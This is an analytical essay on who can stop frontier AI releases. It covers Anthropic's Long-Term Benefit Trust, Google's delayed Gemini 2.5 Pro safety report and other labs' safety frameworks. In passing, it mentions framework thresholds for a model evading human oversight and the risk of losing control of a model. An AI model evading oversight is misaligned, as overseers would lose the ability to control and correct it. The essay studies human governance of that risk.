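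Four days before Anthropic filed those documents, a Wall Street Journal article gave a different impression. Its German version, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), described an opaque trust that could fill the board and block important decisions under undisclosed terms. The two accounts may be compatible. The trust can block a decision indirectly if its directors vote against it, and it could have a right of consent over something rare, such as a sale of the company, without having any say in management. But releasing a model looks like a management or strategy decision, so the filing is good evidence that trustees cannot veto a release.

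Under one narrow exception in the RSP, the trust must approve risk reports that rely heavily on the danger from rivals' models. However, the board only has to consult the trust before amending the RSP, so it could remove this requirement even if every trustee objected.

The trust is also entitled to advance notice of certain actions, including the transfer of a sufficiently capable model to someone else and the transfer of a majority of the company's shares, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026), which the pseudonymous writer loops based on the company's charter. Notice matters most for actions that nobody can undo, such as giving another organization its own copy of a model. But letting customers use Claude over the internet probably doesn't count as transferring it, so an ordinary release would not trigger the notice. Notice gives the trustees time to act through the board,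 but no power to veto the action themselves.

Blocking a model release would take the trustees several steps. They would first ask the directors they had elected to put the release to a vote. Those directors owe their duties to the company and its stockholders, not to the trust, so they might decide that the release should go ahead. The trustees could then remove them and elect others. The duty of care would require the new directors to inform themselves before voting, and management would have no order to obey until the board had voted. If Anthropic had already released the model, the new board could still order the company to withdraw it from its servers, but the trust could not give that order itself.

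The trust cannot remove from the board co-founders Dario Amodei, the chief executive, or his sister Daniela Amodei, the president and board chair, because other stockholders elect them. A board majority could presumably dismiss Dario Amodei as chief executive, as OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, but he would remain a director and still share control of the founders' votes.

### How a tied vote would have ended

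On paper, directors chosen by the trust have been able to outvote the rest of Anthropic's board since April 14, 2026, when the trust appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. Anthropic announced that the appointment gave them a majority. The company had promised that the trust would be able to elect a majority by 2027. The business ethics professor Ewan Kingston answered "Kinda" when asked whether the trust really elects a majority.

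The majority of sitting directors lasted about a month. In May, Jay Kreps, another of the trust's directors, resigned, presumably because of a conflict of interest. By October 7, when loops described the board, the trust had not replaced him:

| Who elects the seat | Directors in October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Common stockholders | Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei |
| Preferred stockholders (investors from earlier funding rounds) | Yasmin Razavi |
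| The LTBT | Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell, Vas Narasimhan, one vacancy |

The six directors could tie, and the charter let the chief executive break a tie. If the trust's three directors had proposed delaying a dangerous model and the other three had opposed them, Amodei would have decided the matter and the release would have gone ahead. The proposal would have failed even without the tie-break, since a board normally needs a majority to act.

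The tie-break does more harm when management needs the board's consent, as it does to change the RSP. If management had proposed to weaken a safeguard and the trust's three directors had all voted no, a 3–3 split would ordinarily have defeated the amendment. With the tie-break, Amodei could have passed his own proposal. A seventh director who sided with the other trust appointees would have reversed both results, by four votes to three.

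The charter did not give the chief executive the tie-break if he was not a director or had a conflict of interest, so Amodei could not have used it to block his own dismissal. A 3–3 vote to dismiss him would still have failed, but if the conflict had also kept him from voting, the trust's directors could have removed him by three votes to two.

These examples assume that directors vote according to who elected them, but boards seldom split along those lines. Razavi represented investors rather than management, and a director chosen by the trust might well accept Amodei's judgment on a release. No public record shows that Anthropic's board has ever split this way. The rule may also have changed, because Anthropic had to amend its charter again to create the new stock for its listing.

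The trust could have filled the vacant seat without anyone's permission, but it apparently had not done so by early December, about seven months after Kreps left. During that time the trustees did recruit Bernanke and Stubbs as fellow trustees. They may have been looking for a candidate willing to take on the demanding job of joining the board of a company about to go public. But if they had needed to stop something in the meantime, they would first have had to find a director.

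### What the founders and employees gained

Anthropic now has five classes of common stock, and most of them separate votes from money:

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the co-founders and other investors | General matters, with at most 49.9% of the vote | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |
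| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | General matters, with 50.1% of the vote | No |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |
| T | The LTBT | Electing and removing most directors | No |

The single Class F share gives the co-founders control of almost everything stockholders decide, except the trust's seats. Issuing new stock doesn't dilute that control. Lichtenberg reports that each co-founder also owns about 240 million Class A shares, and that 846.8 million shares make up about 5% of the company. On those figures, the seven co-founders own roughly a tenth of Anthropic. They have pledged to give away 80% of their holdings, which would leave them with about 2% of the company but still 50.1% of the vote.

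The founders' share also lets them elect every director the trust doesn't choose, so they can normally decide who fills the three remaining seats. Before the listing, investors from earlier rounds had their own seat. If the trust leaves one of its seats empty again, the board will have as many founders' nominees as trust nominees, and no investor representative to cast an independent vote.

The founders' 50.1% of the general vote does not let them choose the trust's directors. Popular AI warns against adding the founders' voting power to the trust's power to choose directors, as if both were shares of the same vote. The founders could win every ordinary stockholder election and still face a board on which the trust holds most seats. This is why public investors have so little influence under Anthropic's structure. They cannot vote out directors who order a delay they dislike.

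Two events would reduce the founders' control. If most of them cannot agree on how to vote, the Class F share's votes are split in the same proportions as the Class A votes, so the other stockholders in effect decide. The share disappears once fewer than three of the seven founders have been at the company for 90 days in a row. Mowshowitz expects the founders to run Anthropic indefinitely, and the trust to run it once enough of them have left.

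The trust might find it harder to remove directors after the founders' share lapses. The board will then divide into three groups of directors serving staggered three-year terms, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report from October 2026. Under Delaware law, stockholders can remove directors from such a board only for cause, unless the charter provides otherwise. Disagreeing with a director about a model's safety would probably not be cause. The trust would therefore need an exemption in the charter to keep its power to remove directors without cause.

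Because the trust controls most board seats, Anthropic is a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's listing rules and is exempt from having a fully independent nominating and governance committee. Anthropic used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, a top executive, on that committee. The trust's power is meant to check management, but here it helped an executive gain a role in the board's governance. The board's safety and risk committee looks more independent. Its two members are Narasimhan and Liddell, both apparently elected by the trust. They are well placed to bring a problem to the other directors, but would need two more votes if the board were divided.

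Investors without votes may have other ways to apply pressure. Microsoft had no vote on OpenAI's board in 2023 when it helped bring Altman back. According to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026), the contracts filed with Anthropic's listing let Google tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets. Anthropic blacked out the targets, but a long delay to an important model could make them harder to meet, and directors would know that when they voted.

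### Who can overrule the trust

Anthropic's 2023 account of the trust says that, from the start, sufficiently large supermajorities of stockholders could change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The trust's lawyers called this "a kind of failsafe" against the trustees, and wrote that the required majority would increase as the company gained experience and its technology became more powerful. They also described the trust as a modest experiment, which helps explain why the company wanted a way to end it.

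Critics asked in 2023 and 2024 whether the supermajority provision made the trust powerless. They had not shown that it did, but Anthropic had given them little reason to believe the trust was strong. The company had not published the size of the supermajority or the trust agreement, so outsiders could not rule out that a few large investors could abolish the trust as soon as it opposed them. There was also little evidence of how the trust had used the powers it already had.

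The threshold now looks higher than they feared. An older version of Anthropic's charter required 85% of the voting power for at least one way of amending the arrangement, starting a year after the trust's powers had fully phased in. That figure comes from Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, an automated fact-check that quotes the charter, so it is weaker evidence than the charter itself. If the figure is right, a few big investors could not have abolished the trust by themselves, because anyone with just over 15% of the votes could have blocked them.

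By September 2026 the charter apparently no longer contained an override. It let Anthropic turn Class T stock into ordinary shares only with the agreement of the trust and supermajorities of several other classes. In loops' view, the way to dismantle the trust must therefore be in the trust agreement. Anthropic filed that agreement and the founders' agreement as exhibits to its registration statement on October 26. The filing largely answered the complaint about secrecy, which critics had first raised three years earlier.

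Another agreement had worried loops. The charter implied that the trust had signed a private voting agreement with stockholders, which might have bound it to appoint certain directors. Companies normally end such agreements when they go public. If any part of this one survived, the trust could have less freedom to choose directors than the Class T stock suggests.

The change in who can use the override is more important. Fortune (June 2026) described a "kill switch" that would let a supermajority of investors end the trust. Fried and Reiter distrust mission guardians whom nobody can remove, so they thought the switch gave Anthropic a better structure than OpenAI. People who worry about dangerous models see it as a flaw, because investors would be most likely to use it when the trust was costing them money.

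Since the listing, the founders' consent has probably mattered more than the investors'. Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The employees' Class E stock, which votes on a few specified protections, seems to exist partly to allow this. Public investors together have at most 49.9% of the general vote, so if the old 85% threshold applied to that vote, they could not reach it without the founders. To reach 85%, the founders would need about 70% of the remaining votes.

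This makes it harder for Wall Street to weaken the trust, but easier for the people it oversees to do so. If the trust tried to stop Amodei from releasing a model, the other founders and the employees could decide whether it kept that power. The founders cannot act without employees' agreement, which gives the trust real protection. Many employees joined Anthropic because they cared about safety, and the trust might win their support if it had found clear evidence of danger.

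But OpenAI's experience in 2023 suggests that employees may side with a chief executive they know against overseers they hardly know. Anthropic's employees also own stock, so a long delay would cost them money. Rijo reports that employees lose their voting stock if they go to work for a rival, so anyone who did so in protest would have no vote.

Anthropic has also planned for the end of the trust's control. Its filing says the aim is to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". According to KSL, if someone not bound by Anthropic's mission acquired the Class T stock, the directors would still have to follow the rules on the company's public benefit purpose. But this would not preserve an independent body that could replace them for neglecting that duty.

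The trust can fill most seats on Anthropic's board, and neither the founders nor the investors can take those seats from it by an ordinary vote. But its power depends on the continued tolerance of the people whose decisions it might need to stop.

### Choosing directors instead of vetoing releases

Anthropic gave the trust power over directors rather than over models because, it wrote in 2023, it wanted directors to have the accountability and incentives to balance profit and public benefit at key junctures. Directors of a public benefit corporation can already put safety ahead of profit. But ordinarily only stockholders can vote them out, so directors who want to stay on the board have good reason to please investors. The trust's power over directors means they no longer have to please only investors.

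The power to elect directors also reaches further than a veto over releases. A board can decide how fast to train a model, whether employees may use it before the public does, and whether to rewrite the safety policy. The training delay of November 2026 came long before there was anything to release, so a trustee who wanted a longer delay could not have used a release veto to get it. Trustees can also elect a director without anyone having to define "safety and security", whereas OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has an approval right over safety matters whose scope depends on an unpublished contract.

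The trustees' power to dismiss directors can affect decisions even if they never use it. A director who knows that the trustees are worried may ask for more tests before the trustees have to insist, and an executive who expects the board to object may never propose a risky release. If this is happening at Anthropic, outsiders would see very little of it. A lack of visible interventions is therefore weak evidence that the trust has no influence, though outsiders would also see none if the trustees agreed with everything.

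Having one body in charge also has advantages. Directors have legal duties, regular meetings and the authority to demand documents from management. If part-time trustees could veto individual releases, the company might end up with two boards in conflict, like those of Ben & Jerry's and Unilever, and executives could exploit the disagreement.

These are good arguments for giving the trust power over the board, but much weaker ones for giving it no other power. A developer can take a model from its final safety decision to public release in a few days. In that time, the trustees would need to learn of the danger, agree among themselves, confront their directors, and perhaps find and brief new ones. They may start late, because under the RSP they receive a risk report only after management has approved it. With four trustees in office, they could also split evenly.

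Replacing directors is a blunt response to a disagreement over one model. Narasimhan or Hastings might be an excellent director who had made one mistake, and the trustees would have to weigh that mistake against the rest of the director's work. Removing several directors of a listed company over a release would also alarm investors and employees and give the founders a chance to overrule the trust. Sensible trustees might therefore hold back unless the danger was extreme, and management, expecting this, could take some risks.

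When Anthropic (2026) announced Bernanke's appointment, it described the trust as a check on how the company develops and deploys AI. That description fits slow decisions fairly well, because if the board kept approving weaker safety policies, the trustees would have time to find directors who took a different view. If a release were planned for the following week, they would mostly have to rely on persuasion.

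Anthropic could let the trustees briefly delay the release of its most capable models, while leaving the final decision to the board. The delay would give the trustees time to use their existing power without making them a second management team. The RSP already gives them an approval right in one case, so the company evidently doesn't consider them unfit to judge a release.

### Who can go to court

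The LTBT is a purpose trust, so it has no beneficiaries who could sue to enforce it. The trust's lawyers explained in 2023 that the trust agreement instead allows enforcement by the company and by groups of stockholders that have held a large enough stake for long enough.

The company and its large stockholders can sue the trustees, but neither is well suited to protecting the public interest. The company's directors would be suing trustees who can dismiss them, probably on the advice of executives who are glad when the trustees don't intervene. Large stockholders have money at stake, so they are more likely to complain that the trustees are too strict than too lenient. If the trustees ignored a serious warning about a model, the people entitled to sue them might be the same people who had wanted it released.

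Since Anthropic's listing, stockholders have needed only $2 million worth of shares to sue the directors for neglecting the public benefit. Before that, they needed a 2% stake, which was worth about $19 billion at the company's May 2026 valuation of $965 billion. An advocacy group with a few wealthy supporters could afford $2 million, and some Anthropic employees probably own that much already.

Such a suit would still be hard to win because the law defers heavily to directors. Investors who think Anthropic gave up too much profit for safety can also use the lower threshold as easily as those who think it took too much risk, and the first group is likely to be larger. A director who votes for a long delay may therefore be more likely to be sued than one who votes for a quick release.

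The trust itself would struggle to bring this kind of claim. Its one share is far less than 2% of the company and, because it carries no economic rights, is unlikely to have a market value of $2 million. The trustees can dismiss a director who neglects the public benefit, but would need other stockholders to sue that director.

State officials have less leverage over Anthropic than over OpenAI, because no charity controls Anthropic. Neither California nor Delaware is publicly known to have an agreement with Anthropic like those they reached with OpenAI. If the trustees left their fourth board seat empty for another year, the founders would have little reason to challenge the vacancy, and members of the public would have no right to do so.

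## Google's late Gemini 2.5 Pro safety report and companies without a separate safety body

On March 25, 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it described as well ahead of rival models, without publishing anything about its safety tests. The first safety document came out 22 days later. Google has no equivalent of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) or OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC). The complaints came instead from journalists, campaigners and British legislators, none of whom could have stopped the release.

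### Three weeks without a safety report

Google had promised safety reports several times. At the White House in July 2023, it agreed to publish one for every major public release more powerful than existing models, and to include its tests for dangerous capabilities in each report. It accepted a similar G7 code of conduct that October and made further promises at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, concluded that the White House pledge almost certainly covered Gemini 2.5 Pro.

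On April 2, a spokesperson told them that Google had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". The next day Tulsee Doshi, the head of product for Gemini, gave TechCrunch a different explanation. She said the model had no safety report because the release was "experimental", a limited rollout to collect feedback before the real launch. But TIME pointed out that Google had already opened the model to all of its hundreds of millions of free users.

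Google then published its safety information in stages. The April 16 model card was six pages long by Fortune's count and eight by TIME's. It had a brief section on safety and did not mention outside testing. On April 28, Google added a 17-page document with the results of specific evaluations. Google concluded in it that the model had made significant but not yet dangerous progress in areas including hacking, and credited "third-party external testers" without naming them. A longer report followed in late June. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a think tank, called the model card "meager". Google told Fortune that any suggestion it had reneged on its commitments was "inaccurate".

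### The legislators' letter and Google's reply

Sixty legislators from across the United Kingdom accused Google of "a troubling breach of trust" in an open letter on August 29 to Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, the division that develops Gemini. The campaign group PauseAI UK organized and published the *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025). The signatories asked Google to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, set a timetable for safety reports, name the government agencies and outside groups that test each model, and give the test dates.

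Other companies also published safety reports late or not at all. OpenAI had taken 22 days to publish one on its Deep Research tool, and xAI had published none for Grok 4, released in July. PauseAI UK's director told TIME that the group had chosen Google because DeepMind is based in London.

A Google DeepMind spokesperson replied that the company was keeping its commitments and that its models underwent rigorous checks, "including by UK AISI and other third-party testers", according to *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025). But Google told TIME that it had shared the model with UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, only after the March release, so the institute's findings could not have influenced the decision to release it. Google also named three outside testers, Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis, but it isn't clear whether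 they had the model any earlier.

PauseAI's *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments* argues that Google broke the spirit of its promise to assess risks before deployment, and explicitly broke its promise to explain how governments and other outsiders take part. The second charge is stronger, because in April Google did not answer reporters' direct questions about the institute. Google's best defense is that the Seoul commitments set no deadline for publishing anything, but a safety report is much less useful to the public once hundreds of millions of people can already use the model.

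The late report did not break Google's safety framework. The version then in force, which Google DeepMind (2025) published that February, did not promise public safety reports. An employee who complained about the missing model card therefore could not have reported it as a breach of the framework.

Under that framework, if a model reached one of Google's danger thresholds, called Critical Capability Levels, a corporate governance body had to approve a safety case before "general availability". A safety case is a reasoned argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. Google could have argued that an "experimental" release was not general availability, however many people used it. That gap could have mattered more than the missing report, but by Google's account Gemini 2.5 Pro had not reached a threshold, so the approval requirement did not apply.

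Less than four weeks after the letter, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.0* (2025) closed the gap by extending the approval rule to all "external deployments". When Google launched Gemini 3 later that year, it published a safety report the same day, gave the AI Security Institute early access to the model and named several outside testers. The letter may have helped, but there is no evidence that it caused these changes. Google's framework still sets no timetable for public reports, although SB 53 has since required developers to publish a report by the day they release a new frontier model.

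### Who decides at Google now

The February 2025 framework named three councils that might approve Google's plan for a model approaching a threshold: Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust & Compliance Council. The AGI Safety Council also had to review periodically how the company was applying the framework. In September 2025, Google removed all three names, along with a sentence saying that such a plan might pause deployment or further development.

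Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026), dated April 2026, is the latest version listed on the company's website. It requires an "appropriate governance function" to find the remaining risk acceptable before Google releases a model that has reached a threshold. The same rule covers high-risk internal uses, such as automating AI research, if the model has reached a threshold for AI research ability or for evading human oversight. The new section on governance is one paragraph long and names no council or officer. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records Google's promise to assign roles and responsibilities for safety, and Google says in the new section that it has done so.

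A GovAI staff member who reviewed the update in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomed its new lower thresholds, which prompt Google to act before a risk becomes severe. But the reviewer objected that Google had not explained who can block a deployment, how escalation works or what happens when internal teams disagree.

Google's *Progress Report* (2026), from February, names Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum as the body that approves model releases. The forum is probably the "governance function" in the framework, but Google does not say so or list the forum's members. The report also describes an AGI Futures Council, made up of senior Google managers and members of the board of Alphabet, Google's parent company. The council makes recommendations on the long-term risks and opportunities of advanced AI, so some directors do discuss safety, but the council has no stated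 role in release decisions.

The framework does not mention Alphabet's board. Directors would most likely learn of a departure from the framework through its annual review, in which Google must assess whether it has followed its own rules. Google must carry out the review sooner if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its adherence has been "materially undermined". The "appropriate corporate governance bodies" then examine the findings. Even if those bodies include the board, directors might not hear of a departure until months after a release. Without the board, managers would be reviewing a report on their own compliance.

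After a release, Google must send major changes in a model's safety case back to the governance function. The framework provides for a revised assessment but does not mention withdrawing the model. Google also "aims" to inform governments if a model has reached a Critical Capability Level and poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety.

It would often be hard to show that Google had departed from its framework. The framework allows Google to consider, when judging whether a risk is acceptable, that a rival's equally capable model has weaker safeguards. OpenAI's framework has a similar exception, but OpenAI must announce when it uses it. Google can also accept weaker security than it recommends if it considers the level adequate. OpenAI and Anthropic have written separate documents for regulators, but Google does not appear to have done so. California would therefore probably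 have to enforce the framework itself, including the discretion it gives managers.

### Microsoft, Meta and xAI

The frameworks that Microsoft, Meta and xAI published in 2025 also relied on managers. At Microsoft, the executives responsible for AI governance, or their delegates, make the final decision about a model that has reached a risk threshold. Microsoft describes its framework as subject to board oversight and independent internal audit, which is more than Google offers, but the framework doesn't require executives to tell the board about departures from it.

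Under Meta's 2025 framework, a leadership team decided whether to approve a model, require more safeguards or ask for further tests. Meta has since adopted an Advanced AI Scaling Framework. *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* counts Meta's report on its newer model, Muse Spark, among those that explain much more explicitly than earlier reports how a model came to be released. xAI's 2025 framework called for "risk owners", staff each responsible for a particular risk.

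None of the three 2025 frameworks required anyone to notify a board committee of a breach.

### Founders who can replace the directors

Even a well-informed board at Alphabet or Meta would have limited power against the founders, who hold enough votes to decide who sits on it. Larry Page and Sergey Brin together hold just over half of the votes at Alphabet, mostly through shares that carry ten votes each. Mark Zuckerberg holds about 60% of the votes at Meta.

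Meta's directors are in a weaker position than Alphabet's, because Zuckerberg is also chief executive and chair. If they blocked a model he wanted to release, he could replace them and the new board could approve it. Page and Brin are directors of Alphabet but do not run it, so its board could overrule the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, unless the founders objected. Neither founder has a majority of the votes alone, so if they disagreed about a model, the other stockholders could decide who prevailed.

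Founder control can also favor safety, as it might at Anthropic, whose founders hold a majority of the ordinary votes. If Zuckerberg wanted to delay a profitable model, no group of investors could outvote him. But founder control protects the public only while the founder is more cautious than the board. If Alphabet or Meta set up an independent safety committee, the founders could elect directors who would abolish it, unless the company had made a binding promise to an outside party, as OpenAI did to California.

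### Speed against independence

The best argument for relying on ordinary management is that it can act quickly. Managers see the test results first and can stop work without briefing part-time directors. OpenAI paused some of its work on Astra in about a day. A company can also hold back a model without a separate safety committee, as Google did in September 2026. It withheld its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the general public and gave only restricted access, according to AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), dated October, runs to more than 90 pages and covers outside testing and the risk of losing control of the model.

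However, management can be just as quick to release a model. In March 2025, Google said it was rolling out Gemini 2.5 Pro to free users because it wanted to get the model to more people "asap". Speed is also a reason not to require a committee's consent, but managers could notify an independent director on the day they depart from the framework without delaying anything.

The opposing argument is that without such a rule, nobody independent is sure to hear of a breach. That is slightly overstated now that SB 53 requires large developers to share certain employees' reports with their directors every quarter. But directors learn of a breach this way only if an employee reports it, and Google's employees may have little to report. Suppose safety staff think a model is too dangerous to release, but the Launch Review forum approves it because a rival's model is no safer. The framework lets the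 forum make that judgment, so the staff might have no violation to report, and no published rule would require anyone to tell Alphabet's directors about the disagreement.

Some of those directors already sit on the AGI Futures Council, so Google could easily fix this by having the forum inform the council whenever it approves a model over the objections of safety staff. The directors could then question the decision, although Page and Brin would still have the votes to replace them.
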